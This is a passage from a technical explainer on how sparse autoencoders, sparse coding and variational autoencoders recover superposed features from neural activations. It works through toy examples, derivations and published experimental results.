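The true values have c = 0.3, but the sparsest code has c = 0, which also gives the smallest total and so the smallest L1 penalty.

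| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sparsest exact code | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| SAE latent value | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The first and second rows differ because h has lost information. The difference between the second and third rows is encoder error, since h contains enough information to find (0.4, 0.2, 0).

Only the encoder's part of the error affects the reconstruction. The total error x − z is (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), which is the sum of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.2, 0). Multiplying the first of these by W gives zero. Multiplying the second gives the missing horizontal part of h. The squared reconstruction error is therefore 0.03, while the squared error in the feature values is 0.50. Cui and colleagues derive the general formula for this difference when D = W:

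‖h − ĥ‖² − ‖x − z‖² = (x − z)ᵀ(WᵀW − I)(x − z)

Here I is the identity matrix, so WᵀW − I contains exactly the interference terms. In the example, it gives 0.03 − 0.50 = −0.47.

How often each cause matters depends on how many features are active. With the triangle, the sparsest exact code equals x whenever at most two features are active, while the one-step encoder is correct only when one feature is active. If each feature is active independently with probability 0.1, the one-step encoder is correct for 90% of non-empty inputs and the sparsest exact code for 99.6%. At a probability of 0.5, the figures are 43% and 86%. With opposite pairs, a better encoder would not help, because information is always lost when both features in a pair are active.

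### Solving for the code one input at a time

A method called sparse coding finds the code by solving an optimisation problem for each input separately. It holds the dictionary fixed and looks for a code that reconstructs h with few or small latent values. One simple procedure starts with z = 0 and repeats the update

z ← ReLU(z + Wᵀ(h − Wz))

The term h − Wz is the part of h that the current code doesn't reconstruct. Because z starts at zero, the first update gives ReLU(Wᵀh), which is exactly the SAE encoder's output, so the encoder's error is the error left by stopping after one step. In the second example, further updates move the code from (0.3, 0, 0) to (0.3, 0.15, 0), then to (0.375, 0.15, 0), and towards (0.4, 0.2, 0). Practical versions use a smaller step size and subtract a small amount at each update to apply an L1 penalty. FISTA, a widely used version, adds momentum so that it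 needs fewer steps.

An SAE avoids this work by amortised inference. Training produces one encoder that must handle every input, so computing each new code takes a single pass through it. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the encoder of a standard dense SAE processed inputs about 11,000 times as fast as orthogonal matching pursuit, a procedure that adds latents one at a time and refits their values by least squares.

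Using an encoder to compute the codes can introduce an amortisation gap, which is the difference between the encoder's code and the best code for that input. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation vector.

The usual SAE encoder is not expressive enough to recover all feature values, even if the directions are right. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this for encoders that apply one linear map followed by a fixed non-linear function, when two or more features can be active and the directions keep all sparse codes distinguishable. The triangle shows why. Suppose latent 1 computes e·h before the ReLU. Reading feature 1 correctly alongside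 feature 2 requires e·w₁ = 1 and e·w₂ = 0, and reading it correctly alongside feature 3 also requires e·w₃ = 0. But w₁ = −w₂ − w₃, so if e·w₂ and e·w₃ are both 0, e·w₁ must be 0 too. A bias doesn't help, because it would add the same error to every reading.

The theorem covers every possible sparse input but doesn't give the size of the gap on typical ones. O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active per input. They gave each method the true dictionary and scored its codes by the average correlation between each latent and the true values of its matched feature. An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder. Optimising the codes for each input, starting from the SAE's codes, scored highest.

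When O'Neill and colleagues trained the two encoders directly on the true codes, they ranked in the same order, so the reconstruction loss doesn't explain the ranking. The best encoder with a hidden layer then had a correlation about 0.1 higher than the encoder without one. The lead of per-input optimisation over both encoders is harder to interpret. The feature values came from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative. The encoders' ReLU latents can't represent negative values, but the optimisation problem as stated allows them.

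The gap may also be small in practice, at least as measured by reconstruction error. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* studies dictionaries in which each latent connects to only a few neurons. With seven connections per latent, the trained encoder and a single-step form of matching pursuit selected sets of active latents that overlapped by about 82%. Refitting the latent values by least squares reduced the relative reconstruction error by only 0.024. This doesn't show that the values were nearly right, because lost information can't be detected from the reconstruction.

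Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger encoder might extract features that the language model can't access. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on GPT-2 and asked another language model to predict, from a short description of a latent, when that latent would activate. Latents from the encoder with a hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for the SAE and for per-input sparse coding. They conclude that interpretability doesn't require a simple encoder, which seems fair. But a latent can be easy to describe even if GPT-2 doesn't use it, so the result doesn't resolve Bricken and colleagues' concern. It also doesn't support per-input sparse coding, although O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they tuned it badly.

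### New combinations of features

An encoder also depends on which features occurred together in its training data. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested what happens when those combinations change. They built activation vectors from random directions, with a fixed number of active features whose values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. They then used a simple classifier to predict from the codes whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5.

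They compared four kinds of SAE with FISTA, which they ran on three types of dictionary: the true dictionary, one learned by alternating between solving for codes and updating the directions, and the one taken from each trained SAE. They also trained linear classifiers directly on h.

With the true dictionary, FISTA was accurate at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. Its codes had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true values on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones, and the classifier's accuracy on new combinations was about 97%. So most of the information was still in h. A calculation by Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggests this could also hold for language models. Ignoring constant factors, recovering 100 active features out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a method like FISTA, but about 20,000 with a purely linear reading. A typical language model layer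 has 4,096 dimensions.

The SAEs did much worse, with correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.4. Replacing their encoders with FISTA while keeping their dictionaries made little difference, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is the dictionary rather than the encoder. More training data didn't bring the SAEs level with FISTA. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, FISTA with its own learned dictionary improved from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the number of training examples rose from 100 to 1,000, while the TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 examples. But at 5,000 features, the alternating method also failed to learn the directions.

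A better encoder can't make up for a bad dictionary, but when the dictionary is good, the encoder appears to become a serious source of error. The TopK SAE with 100 features is the most relevant case because, unlike the others, it learned mostly correct directions. About 90% of its decoder directions were close to the true ones, with an average cosine of 0.93. Yet only about half of the latents its encoder activated belonged to features that were present. FISTA's codes from the same dictionary had a correlation of about 0.87 with the true values on new combinations.

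A more expressive encoder is not enough to fix this. In a smaller experiment with three features in two dimensions, the training data contained features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder. Its codes were then almost perfect on the training pairs but completely wrong on the new pair, because the encoder represented every input as one of the training pairs. Activation vectors from features 1 and 3 fall in the part of the plane between w₁ and w₃, and no training input with two active features lay there. FISTA does not depend on which pairs appeared in training, since it uses only the dictionary and the current h.

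Nobody has yet run this test on a language model, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare the accuracy of classifiers that use each method's codes for ordinary text. On Gemma-2-2B, the average accuracy over eight datasets was 95.8% with FISTA and its own learned dictionary, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with the raw activation vectors. FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets, but its lead over the raw vectors is too small to show that solving for the code recovers feature values that matter for these tasks.

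### The reweighted SAE

Cui and colleagues propose to keep the one-step encoder and change the loss. Their reweighted SAE multiplies the reconstruction error of each neuron by a weight γᵢ:

loss = average of Σᵢ γᵢ²(hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

Neurons that mix many features get small weights, and neurons that mostly represent one feature get weights near 1. This weighting is meant to shrink the interference terms that separate the loss on h from the loss on x. Nobody knows how much a neuron in a real network mixes features, so the method uses the variance of the neuron's activation, raised to an adjustable power, as a substitute. Cui and colleagues argue that neurons with high variance tend to represent fewer features.

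The reweighted SAE was tested on toy data with 200 features and 20 dimensions. When many features were active together, its latent values were closer to the true feature values than an ordinary SAE's, though both reconstructed h about equally well.

On Pythia-160M there are no true values to compare with, so Cui and colleagues used an automatic interpretability score like the one in the GPT-2 experiment, based on how accurately a language model predicts when a latent activates. Average accuracy over the model's twelve layers rose from 76.1% to 79.8%, with gains of 0.8 to 6.9 points in individual layers. With a weaker version of the weighting, the average gain was only 1.4 points, and two layers did slightly worse. The gain is modest, and the score doesn't measure whether the latent values are right, because a latent that returns 0.3 whenever the true value is 0.7 could still be easy to describe.

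The theoretical argument for the method is also weaker than it looks. Bringing two losses closer in value doesn't ensure the same code minimises both. And the weights act only on errors in h, so they can't restore information that h has lost. In the first example, the reconstruction is exact, so the weighted loss is zero whatever the weights are. In the second, the weights can change how much the missing horizontal part of h adds to the loss, but they can't recover the 0.3 that all three features have lost.

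## What do the posterior means of a Gaussian variational autoencoder recover?

An SAE with the right directions can still return wrong values when several features are active together. A VAE with the standard Gaussian prior misreads even a single active feature, so it does worse than an SAE in the simplest case, despite often having a deeper encoder and estimating a spread as well as a centre for every latent. When the decoder is linear, an exact formula for the posterior means shows why.

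### The posterior mean for a linear decoder

Suppose h averages to zero over the data, so the model needs no biases. The decoder multiplies the sampled code μ + σε by D. Noise in latent i therefore shifts the reconstruction by σᵢεᵢdᵢ. These shifts are independent and average to zero, so the expected squared error is

‖h − Dμ‖² + Σᵢ σᵢ²‖dᵢ‖²

Putting this into the VAE loss separates the means from the variances:

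loss = ‖h − Dμ‖²/(2s²) + ½‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ½[(1 + ‖dᵢ‖²/s²)σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²]

Only the first two terms contain μ. Setting their derivative to zero gives Dᵀ(h − Dμ) = s²μ, and solving for μ gives

μ = (DᵀD + s²I)⁻¹Dᵀh = Dᵀ(DDᵀ + s²I)⁻¹h

This is ridge regression, which fits h by least squares while penalising the sum of the squared latent values. The best variances, σᵢ² = s²/(s² + ‖dᵢ‖²), are the same for every input. If the decoder has the true directions (D = W), the posterior mean is Wᵀ(WWᵀ + s²I)⁻¹h.

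*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) obtains the same formula for a linear VAE and shows that, at every stationary point of training, the encoder's means are the exact posterior means for its decoder. That makes μ the expected code given h, assuming that the codes follow the prior and h contains Gaussian noise of variance s². No other estimate has a lower expected squared error if the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, but sparse features do not follow that distribution.

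A stronger encoder can't improve on this. The derivation finds the best μ for each h separately and assumes nothing about how the encoder computes it. The best μ is still a fixed linear function of h, so a deep encoder trained with a linear decoder can at best match a linear one. Lucas and colleagues trained linear decoders with several encoders on MNIST handwritten digits, and the nonlinear encoders did not outperform the linear one. The errors below therefore do not come from an amortisation gap like the SAE's.

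### The three directions again

For the three directions at 120°, WWᵀ is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so the formula reduces to

μ = Wᵀh/(1.5 + s²)

If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the dot products Wᵀh are (1, −½, −½). With noise near zero, the posterior means are (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). They reconstruct h perfectly, but the first value is a third too small and the other two should be zero. The SAE encoder applies a ReLU to the same dot products and returns (1, 0, 0).

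The KL term is lower for a wrong code than for the true one. Every code that reconstructs this h exactly has the form (1 + c, c, c), because the three directions add up to zero. The KL term penalises the sum of squares, which is 1 for the true values (c = 0) and 0.67 at c = −⅓, so it favours spreading a value over several latents. An L1 penalty would favour keeping the value in one latent, because the absolute values add up to 1 for the true code and 1.33 at c = −⅓.

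In this example, each posterior mean equals the true value minus the average of the three true values. The table also includes the previous section's input, which has three active features.

| | One active feature | Three active features |
|---|---|---|
| True values | (1, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) |
| SAE latent values | (1, 0, 0) | (0.3, 0, 0) |
| VAE posterior means | (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) | (0.2, 0, −0.2) |
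| Squared error of SAE values | 0 | 0.50 |
| Squared error of VAE values | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The VAE reconstructs h exactly in both columns, while the SAE does so only in the first. Ranking the two models by reconstruction would put the VAE first, although its values are further from the truth for both inputs.

With n features in m dimensions and little noise, each posterior mean contains, on average, a fraction m/n of its own feature's value. This fraction is ⅔ for the triangle and about 3% for the 3,200 features in 100 dimensions that Korznikov and colleagues used. A latent can still be useful when the fraction is this small. If the directions are spread evenly, the posterior means are the dot products multiplied by m/n, so the signal and interference shrink equally, and multiplying by n/m restores both. Rescaling the first code in the table by 1.5 gives (1, −½, −½). A ReLU then gives the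 correct answer by removing the interference from the latents of absent features, which the VAE here has no way to do.

The posterior variances don't indicate the error either. With s² = 0.01, the encoder assigns each latent a variance of about 0.01, which suggests that its estimates of all three features are precise. Under the VAE's own assumptions, the correct variance is about 0.34, because the three features could rise or fall together without changing h. This uncertainty is shared among the latents, and an encoder that outputs a separate variance for each one can't represent it.

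### Learning the decoder

So far the VAE has had the true directions. Learning them introduces an ambiguity that sparsity removed in the earlier example of a rotated code. With a linear decoder and a standard Gaussian prior, h has a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix DDᵀ + s²I, so the likelihood of the data depends on D only through DDᵀ. As in that example, replacing D with DQ for any rotation Q leaves DDᵀ unchanged, so every rotated dictionary fits the data equally well. The prior doesn't change either, because a standard Gaussian has the same shape in every direction.

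In the triangle, one such rotation turns the true dictionary into

```
WQ  =  [ 1.22   0     0 ]
       [ 0      1.22  0 ]
```

The first latent now measures the horizontal position of h, the second measures the vertical position, and the third has no effect on the reconstruction. Feature 1 appears only in the second latent, but features 2 and 3 each appear in both the first and the second. This dictionary has the same likelihood as W.

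The VAE's loss can, because its encoder uses a separate variance for each latent. Inserting the best means and variances into the loss leaves

½hᵀ(DDᵀ + s²I)⁻¹h + ½Σᵢ ln(1 + ‖dᵢ‖²/s²)

Rotating the dictionary doesn't affect the first term. The second term depends on the lengths of the decoder directions and, by Hadamard's inequality for determinants, is smallest when the directions are orthogonal. With s² = 0.01, the second term is 6.9 for the three true directions and 5.0 for the rotated dictionary. Even if training started from the true dictionary, it could lower the loss by 1.9 per input by moving to the rotated one.

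An m-dimensional space can have at most m non-zero orthogonal directions. Any other latents must have a decoder direction of zero, which makes them inactive. A linear VAE therefore can't have a separate latent for each feature in superposition, however many latents it has. In the triangle, two latents remain active for three features. The average cosine between each true direction and its closest decoder direction, ignoring sign, is still 0.91, because every direction in a plane is within 45° of one of two perpendicular axes. In such a small example, a score like MMCS would not reveal the failure.

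Lucas and colleagues show that a linear VAE learns the principal components, the orthogonal directions along which the data vary most, each scaled according to its variance. The result requires these variances to be distinct. In the triangle they are equal if the features are equally common, so any pair of perpendicular axes would do. Lucas and colleagues assume no more latents than dimensions, but the argument above covers additional latents, which stay inactive. They also prove that the VAE loss adds no local optima to those of the likelihood. When they trained linear VAEs on 1,000 digit images, the final loss was essentially the same as the exact optimum for principal components. Unlike the SAEs that got stuck on composed features, a linear VAE learns the wrong directions when training succeeds.

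Principal components match feature directions only in special cases. If the features are uncorrelated, have orthogonal directions and differ in variance, a linear VAE recovers them up to sign and scale. If two features with equal variance have directions 45° apart, the first principal component lies halfway between them and the second is perpendicular to it, so neither component matches a feature direction.

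Sparsity doesn't help the VAE find the features either, because the loss, averaged over the data, depends on h only through its covariance matrix. If the triangle's features are active one at a time, the activation vectors lie on three rays, and the feature directions are easy to see in a plot. But a round Gaussian cloud with the same covariance would give the same VAE, so the VAE can't use the sparsity that lets an SAE find the rays.

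The covariance also determines how many latents remain active. In the linear model, a principal component gets an active latent only if its variance exceeds s². With s² = 0.01, a feature that takes the values 0 and 1 and whose direction is orthogonal to those of all other features disappears from the code if it is active on less than about 1% of inputs. In nonlinear VAEs with 200 latents trained on MNIST, Lucas and colleagues found that about 90% of the latents were inactive with s² = 10, 27% with s² = 1 and none with s² = 0.01. The pattern was less regular on photographs of faces. When the models learned s² themselves, the inactive share on MNIST ranged from 17% to 74% depending on the starting value of s². The number of active latents is therefore a poor estimate of the number of features.

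### Nonlinear decoders

VAEs with nonlinear decoders had a reputation for finding meaningful latents, such as one that changes only the direction in which a pictured face is looking. Researchers call a code disentangled when each latent responds to one underlying factor of the data in this way. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace this ability to the same separate variances. (PCA stands for principal component analysis.)

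Their explanation is that giving a latent a small noise variance raises the KL term, so the encoder has limited precision to distribute and should give most of it to the latents that affect the output most. In their example, a linear decoder has two latents whose directions have squared lengths of 50 and 3. With total precision fixed, the noise causes an average squared error of at least 24.5. Rotating the code by 45° changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises this minimum to 52.4. The reconstruction from the means is the same in both cases, but the rotated code is more vulnerable to noise because both latents now need high precision.

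For a nonlinear decoder, Rolínek and colleagues prove that minimising the error from the noise, at a fixed KL loss, makes small changes in different latents move the output in orthogonal directions at every data point. They assume that every latent is either clearly active or ignored by the decoder, and that there are fewer active latents than output dimensions. In their experiments, the approximation behind the first assumption held for more than 90% of training time.

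As a control to isolate the cause, they also trained β-VAEs, in which a factor β multiplies the KL term, and compared them with a version whose encoder could output correlations between latents as well as separate variances. On images of simple shapes with known positions, sizes and orientations, the ordinary version scored 0.33 for disentanglement on a scale from 0 to 1. The version with correlations scored 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. On data made by linearly embedding a flat square in three dimensions, the ordinary version scored 0.99 and the version with correlations scored 0.71.

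The VAE scored 0.99 on factors that suited it. There were two factors in three dimensions, and the near-perfect score together with an orthogonal decoder suggests that their directions were roughly orthogonal. Features in superposition outnumber the dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal. A nonlinear decoder could in principle use different latents for different inputs, but the theorem allows no more active latents than dimensions at any one input. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) points out that VAEs can still serve as sparse autoencoders. They prune unneeded latents by a different mechanism, however.

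### What no method can learn from the data alone

A better training objective might not solve the problem. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. They show that for any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, infinitely many invertible functions mix the factors into new variables with the same joint distribution, such that changing any one factor changes all the new variables.

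A 45° rotation mixes two independent standard Gaussian factors without changing their joint distribution. If the factors are instead uniform between 0 and 1, one can transform each into a standard Gaussian, rotate the pair and then reverse the transformation. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same data from the mixed variables as the original decoder produces from the true factors. No method can therefore identify the true factors from the data alone.

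The theorem does not rule out recovery in the toy models discussed here, for two reasons. First, it allows arbitrary decoders, while h = Wx allows only linear ones. Mixing uniformly distributed factors takes a nonlinear function, which a linear decoder can't undo. Locatello and colleagues point to linear independent component analysis, which can recover independent factors from a linear mixture if they aren't Gaussian. This first reason doesn't apply to Gaussian features, because a rotation mixes them and a linear decoder can undo it. Second, the theorem assumes that the factors have a density, and a sparse feature that is exactly zero on most inputs doesn't have one.

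Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six VAE-based methods on seven datasets. The random seed and hyperparameters affected disentanglement more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors. The theorem doesn't predict how badly practical methods will do on particular data, so this experiment is better evidence that good results from VAEs were partly due to luck and selection.

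### A toy test of a variational SAE

In June 2025, researchers proposed replacing SAEs with a variational SAE (V-SAE), which is a VAE with a linear decoder. They reported that it recovered true features where standard SAEs did poorly. They sampled 10,000 sets of feature values from Gaussian distributions with six kinds of covariance, multiplied them by a matrix of true directions and added noise. They then compared a VAE with 32 latents to an SAE trained with an L1 penalty.

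| Features | SAE error | VAE error | SAE non-zero latents | VAE non-zero latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, orthogonal, variances 1 and 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 8 | 12 |
| Two, 45° apart, equal variance | 0.020 | 0.014 | 8 | 12 |
| Three, all correlated at 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 10 | 14 |
| Three, all correlated at −0.8 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 10 | 13 |
| Correlated and anticorrelated groups | 0.028 | 0.020 | 11 | 14 |
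| Random covariance matrix | 0.032 | 0.025 | 12 | 15 |

The VAE's mean squared reconstruction error was 22–33% lower than the SAE's in every case. But the results do not measure feature recovery, because neither this error nor the number of non-zero latents compares the learned directions or values with the true ones. The researchers describe the VAE's sparsity as comparable or higher, yet its codes had more non-zero latents in all six cases. Those extra latents may account for part of its lower error, and the SAE's L1 penalty may account for another part. Posterior means are almost never exactly zero, so the VAE's counts must depend on a cut-off that the description of the experiment does not give.

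Taken at face value, the counts are evidence that the autoencoders did not recover the features. If the first case contained only two features, a correct code would have at most two non-zero latents, but the SAE used 8 and the VAE used 12. The first four cases would also involve no superposition, because they would have only two or three features and the encoder receives 32 inputs.

A more basic problem is that the features are Gaussian. Ignoring noise, h is then also Gaussian, and its covariance matrix contains everything that can be learned about W from the data. Many different sets of directions produce the same covariance, so no method, including the SAE, could identify the true set. In the first case, a VAE with the standard prior could find the right directions, because orthogonal features with different variances happen to be principal components. That success would depend on the choice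 of W, since other directions with other features would have produced identical data.

The experiment's main claim was that a correlated prior recovers features much more cleanly than the standard one. The reported numbers include only one set of VAE results per case, so they can't support this claim. In theory, learning the prior's covariance matrix along with D should make recovery harder, because one can then multiply D by any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, and adjust the prior to compensate. For every rotation of the code, some of these combinations of D and prior also suit an encoder with separate variances, so the VAE no longer favors even the principal components.

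It's not entirely clear what data the researchers used. One group of plots is labelled as having features with varying sparsity, which suggests that at least some features were zero on many inputs, but the written procedure describes only Gaussian sampling. The fourth case can't have been as described, because three variables can't all have a correlation of −0.8 with one another; the lowest possible value is −0.5. If the features were sparse, the data would have contained information about their directions, but a linear-decoder VAE with the standard prior would still not have used it, since its loss depends only on the covariance.

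Tests on language models have not supported the variational approach either. Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) found that it made performance worse and did not improve interpretability. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) examined why on a one-layer language model, using a version that keeps only the largest latents. The released code fixes every posterior variance at 1 and doesn't sample, which reduces the KL term to ½‖μ‖² and makes the model a TopK SAE with a penalty on squared latent values. When Baker and Li turned on sampling and let the model learn its variances, the share of variance explained was at most 0.33 with a KL term and 0.35 without one, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary TopK SAE. The model adds noise before it selects the largest latents, so two passes over the same token selected sets of latents that overlapped only slightly more than random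 sets would.

### Correlated means

Posterior means are also harder to interpret because they can be correlated even when the sampled latents are not. Several of the methods that Locatello and colleagues tested in 2019 push the latents to be statistically independent, but the training objective applies this pressure to the sampled values. Increasing the pressure generally made the sampled latents less dependent on one another but the posterior means more dependent. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlations between the means. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a larger study with more than 14,000 models, again found correlated means alongside uncorrelated samples.

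*Be More Active!* (Bonheme and Grzes, 2024) attributes the correlation between the means to inactive latents, though at the time it looked like a defect of the means as a representation. In the linear optimum, an inactive latent has a mean of exactly zero and the active means are uncorrelated, but trained nonlinear networks don't match this exactly. Suppose the mean of an active latent has a variance of 1, and the mean of an inactive latent is always 0.05 times as large. The two means are perfectly correlated, but sampling adds noise with a variance of about 1 to the inactive latent, which reduces the correlation between the samples to about 0.05. Stronger regularisation makes more latents inactive, which fits the trend that Locatello and colleagues observed.

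Bonheme and Grzes regard inactive latents as uninformative. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) qualify this slightly in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*. When they rescaled the latents to a common size, including the inactive ones gave classifiers a small but consistent improvement. They suggest that inactive latents often carry some information on a very small scale.

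This matters when comparing latents with known features, because correlation does not depend on scale. An inactive latent that faintly copies an active one can correlate almost perfectly with a true feature even though the decoder doesn't use it, so it is safer to remove inactive latents before matching the rest to features. Rolínek and colleagues, for example, count a latent as active only if the standard deviation of its mean across the data exceeds 0.5. The faint copy in the example above has a standard deviation of 0.05, so this rule would exclude it.

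## Can a variational autoencoder be made to give sparse codes?

SAEs and VAEs both leave latents unused, but in different ways. An SAE has adaptive sparsity, which means the set of non-zero latents changes from input to input. For example, a latent for Arabic script can be zero on an English sentence and large on an Arabic one. A standard VAE tends towards fixed sparsity, where the same latents are active on every input and the rest are always inactive. Fixed sparsity suits data with a few properties that always have some value, such as the position and size of an object in a picture, but not features in superposition, because most of them are absent from any given input.

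### Why the same latents stay active

The VAE's noise causes the difference. When latent i isn't useful for reconstructing an input, the KL term favours a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the latent pure noise. With a linear decoder, this noise adds σᵢ²‖dᵢ‖²/(2s²) to the loss, so it harms reconstruction unless the decoder direction dᵢ is close to zero. But all inputs share dᵢ, so setting it to zero removes the latent from every reconstruction, including those where it is useful.

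Suppose a decoder direction has length 1, s² = 0.01, and the matching feature has the value 1 on one input in ten and is absent from the rest. The VAE has three options:

- It can let the latent return to the prior whenever the feature is absent. The noise then costs 50 on each of those inputs, or about 45 on average over all inputs.
- It can give up the latent altogether. This costs nothing when the feature is absent and 50 when it is present, or 5 on average.
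- It can keep the variance at about 0.01 on every input. The noise and the KL term then cost 2.3 even when the feature is absent, and the average is about 2.4.

Keeping the latent precise on every input gives the lowest loss, even though its feature is absent from nine inputs out of ten. The formula for the linear decoder gives the same result in general, because the best variances do not depend on h.

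A nonlinear decoder could ignore a latent's noise on some inputs, provided that another latent is always active and indicates when to do so. Lu, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* that this is hard in practice because the always-active latent has to do two jobs at once and the decoder needs a lot of capacity to use it. With enough capacity, a VAE can also memorise a finite training set through a single active latent, so a larger decoder makes overfitting more likely.

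### Latents that switch on and off

Some VAEs learn latents that are active on inputs with a certain property and inactive on the others. Clapham and colleagues call these latents mixed. The posterior variance of a mixed latent is near 0 when the latent is active and near 1 when it is inactive. Their study used image data and VAEs with convolutional decoders, which are nonlinear.

The posterior means alone can't identify a mixed latent. Clapham and colleagues measure how much information a latent carries by the entropy of its means, which is high when the means vary a lot across inputs. This entropy separates inactive latents from the rest, but mixed and always-active latents can both have high values. The variances are more useful because they stay close to one value if a latent is always active or always inactive, but jump between two values if it is mixed. Their entropy is therefore highest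 for a latent that is active on half the inputs. One can also compute the KL term for each input and look for latents where it is large on some inputs and close to zero on others.

Researchers have often counted every latent that is neither clearly active nor clearly inactive as mixed. Clapham and colleagues point out that this fails under strong regularisation, where some latents are not active, inactive or mixed. A latent labelled mixed may therefore not switch cleanly between active and inactive.

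A posterior mean of 0 is ambiguous for a mixed latent. Suppose a latent measures how far an object is from the centre of a picture. A mean of 0 with a small variance indicates that the object is in the centre, but with a variance near 1 it indicates that the latent is off, perhaps because the picture contains no such object. Reading only the means would make the two pictures seem alike.

### Sparse codes with one fixed set of latents

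Fixed sparsity is a strength if the same few features account for the whole dataset. Wipf (2023) proved in *Marginalization is not Marginal* that a VAE can then find the smallest set of dictionary directions that reconstructs every activation vector exactly. The dictionary is known and may contain more directions than h has dimensions, but the data use only a few of them. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, so the known exact methods can take exponentially long.

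Wipf's VAE learns a linear encoder and one weight for each known direction. As the assumed noise s² goes to zero, every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, and the true feature values can be computed from it. So training can't get stuck in a wrong solution, whereas the SAEs in the composed-feature example apparently did.

The triangle shows why the loss is lower for the smaller set. Suppose only feature 1 ever occurs, its squared value averages 1, and s² = 0.01. The VAE can reconstruct the data with latent 1 alone, or with latents 2 and 3 together, because w₁ = −(w₂ + w₃). With the best weights for each, the loss is about 2.7 lower for latent 1 alone, because latents 2 and 3 would also produce horizontal variation. The data don't have this variation, so predicting it lowers the likelihood. This penalty grows without limit as s² goes to zero.

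The theorem has demanding conditions:

- Fewer than m features may occur in the entire dataset, where m is the number of dimensions.
- The features must differ sufficiently in overall strength.
- The encoder must output a full covariance matrix, which records how the uncertainties of different latents are related, instead of a separate variance for each latent.

The covariance condition excludes the usual VAE. Wipf shows that with separate variances, as s² goes to zero, the loss becomes that of an ordinary autoencoder with a logarithmic sparsity penalty, and the guarantee is lost. He also proves that no sparsity penalty gives ordinary autoencoders of this type the same guarantee, because with some dictionaries there are always feature values that meet the theorem's conditions on the data but still lead to bad minima.

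Wipf's simulations agree with the theory. When the features differed widely in strength, the VAE with a full covariance matrix recovered the true values almost every time, up to the largest number of features that any method could handle. When all features were equally strong, it failed more often but still did better than the alternatives. The VAE with separate variances did better than the ordinary autoencoder only when he added noise to the data.

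The first condition is the most restrictive for reading features in superposition. The dictionary can have more directions than dimensions, but the number of features that occur in the data must not exceed the number of dimensions. In the triangle, the theorem covers only datasets in which a single feature ever appears. The VAE is also given the dictionary, whereas a researcher studying a language model has to learn it.

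### VAEase

Lu and colleagues, who include Wipf, propose a small change that lets a VAE use different latents for different inputs. They call the resulting model VAEase. It processes an activation vector in four steps:

1. The encoder computes a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each latent, as in any VAE.
2. The model draws a sample zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ.
3. It multiplies each sample by one minus the standard deviation, z̃ᵢ = (1 − σᵢ)zᵢ.
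4. The decoder reconstructs h from the values z̃ᵢ.

The prior and the KL term stay the same. If a latent's posterior matches the prior, σᵢ = 1 and the decoder receives exactly zero instead of noise. If σᵢ is close to 0, the sample passes through almost unchanged. The decoder can therefore keep a useful direction for a latent that is off on most inputs.

With a linear decoder, the noise in latent i now adds σᵢ²(1 − σᵢ)²‖dᵢ‖²/(2s²) to the loss. In the example with a decoder direction of length 1 and s² = 0.01, a VAEase latent adds nothing to the loss when its feature is absent, while an ordinary VAE latent adds 2.3. When the feature has the value 1, both add about 2.8. Intermediate standard deviations raise the loss, to about 3.5 at σ = 0.47 when the feature is absent, so the latent tends to be either on or off. For feature values below about 0.21, leaving the latent off gives a lower loss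 than turning it on, much as a JumpReLU latent returns zero below its threshold.

The gated mean (1 − σᵢ)μᵢ is a better latent value to read than the posterior mean μᵢ. At the best setting in this example, a feature value of 1 gives a posterior mean of about 1.11 and a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the decoder receives (1 − 0.11) × 1.11 ≈ 0.99 on average.

Lu and colleagues explain why simply giving the decoder the standard deviations as extra inputs fails. The encoder could put the information about h into the standard deviations, and the decoder could then ignore the samples. The KL term would do little to prevent this and would not favour a sparse code. In VAEase, the standard deviations can instead only scale the samples.

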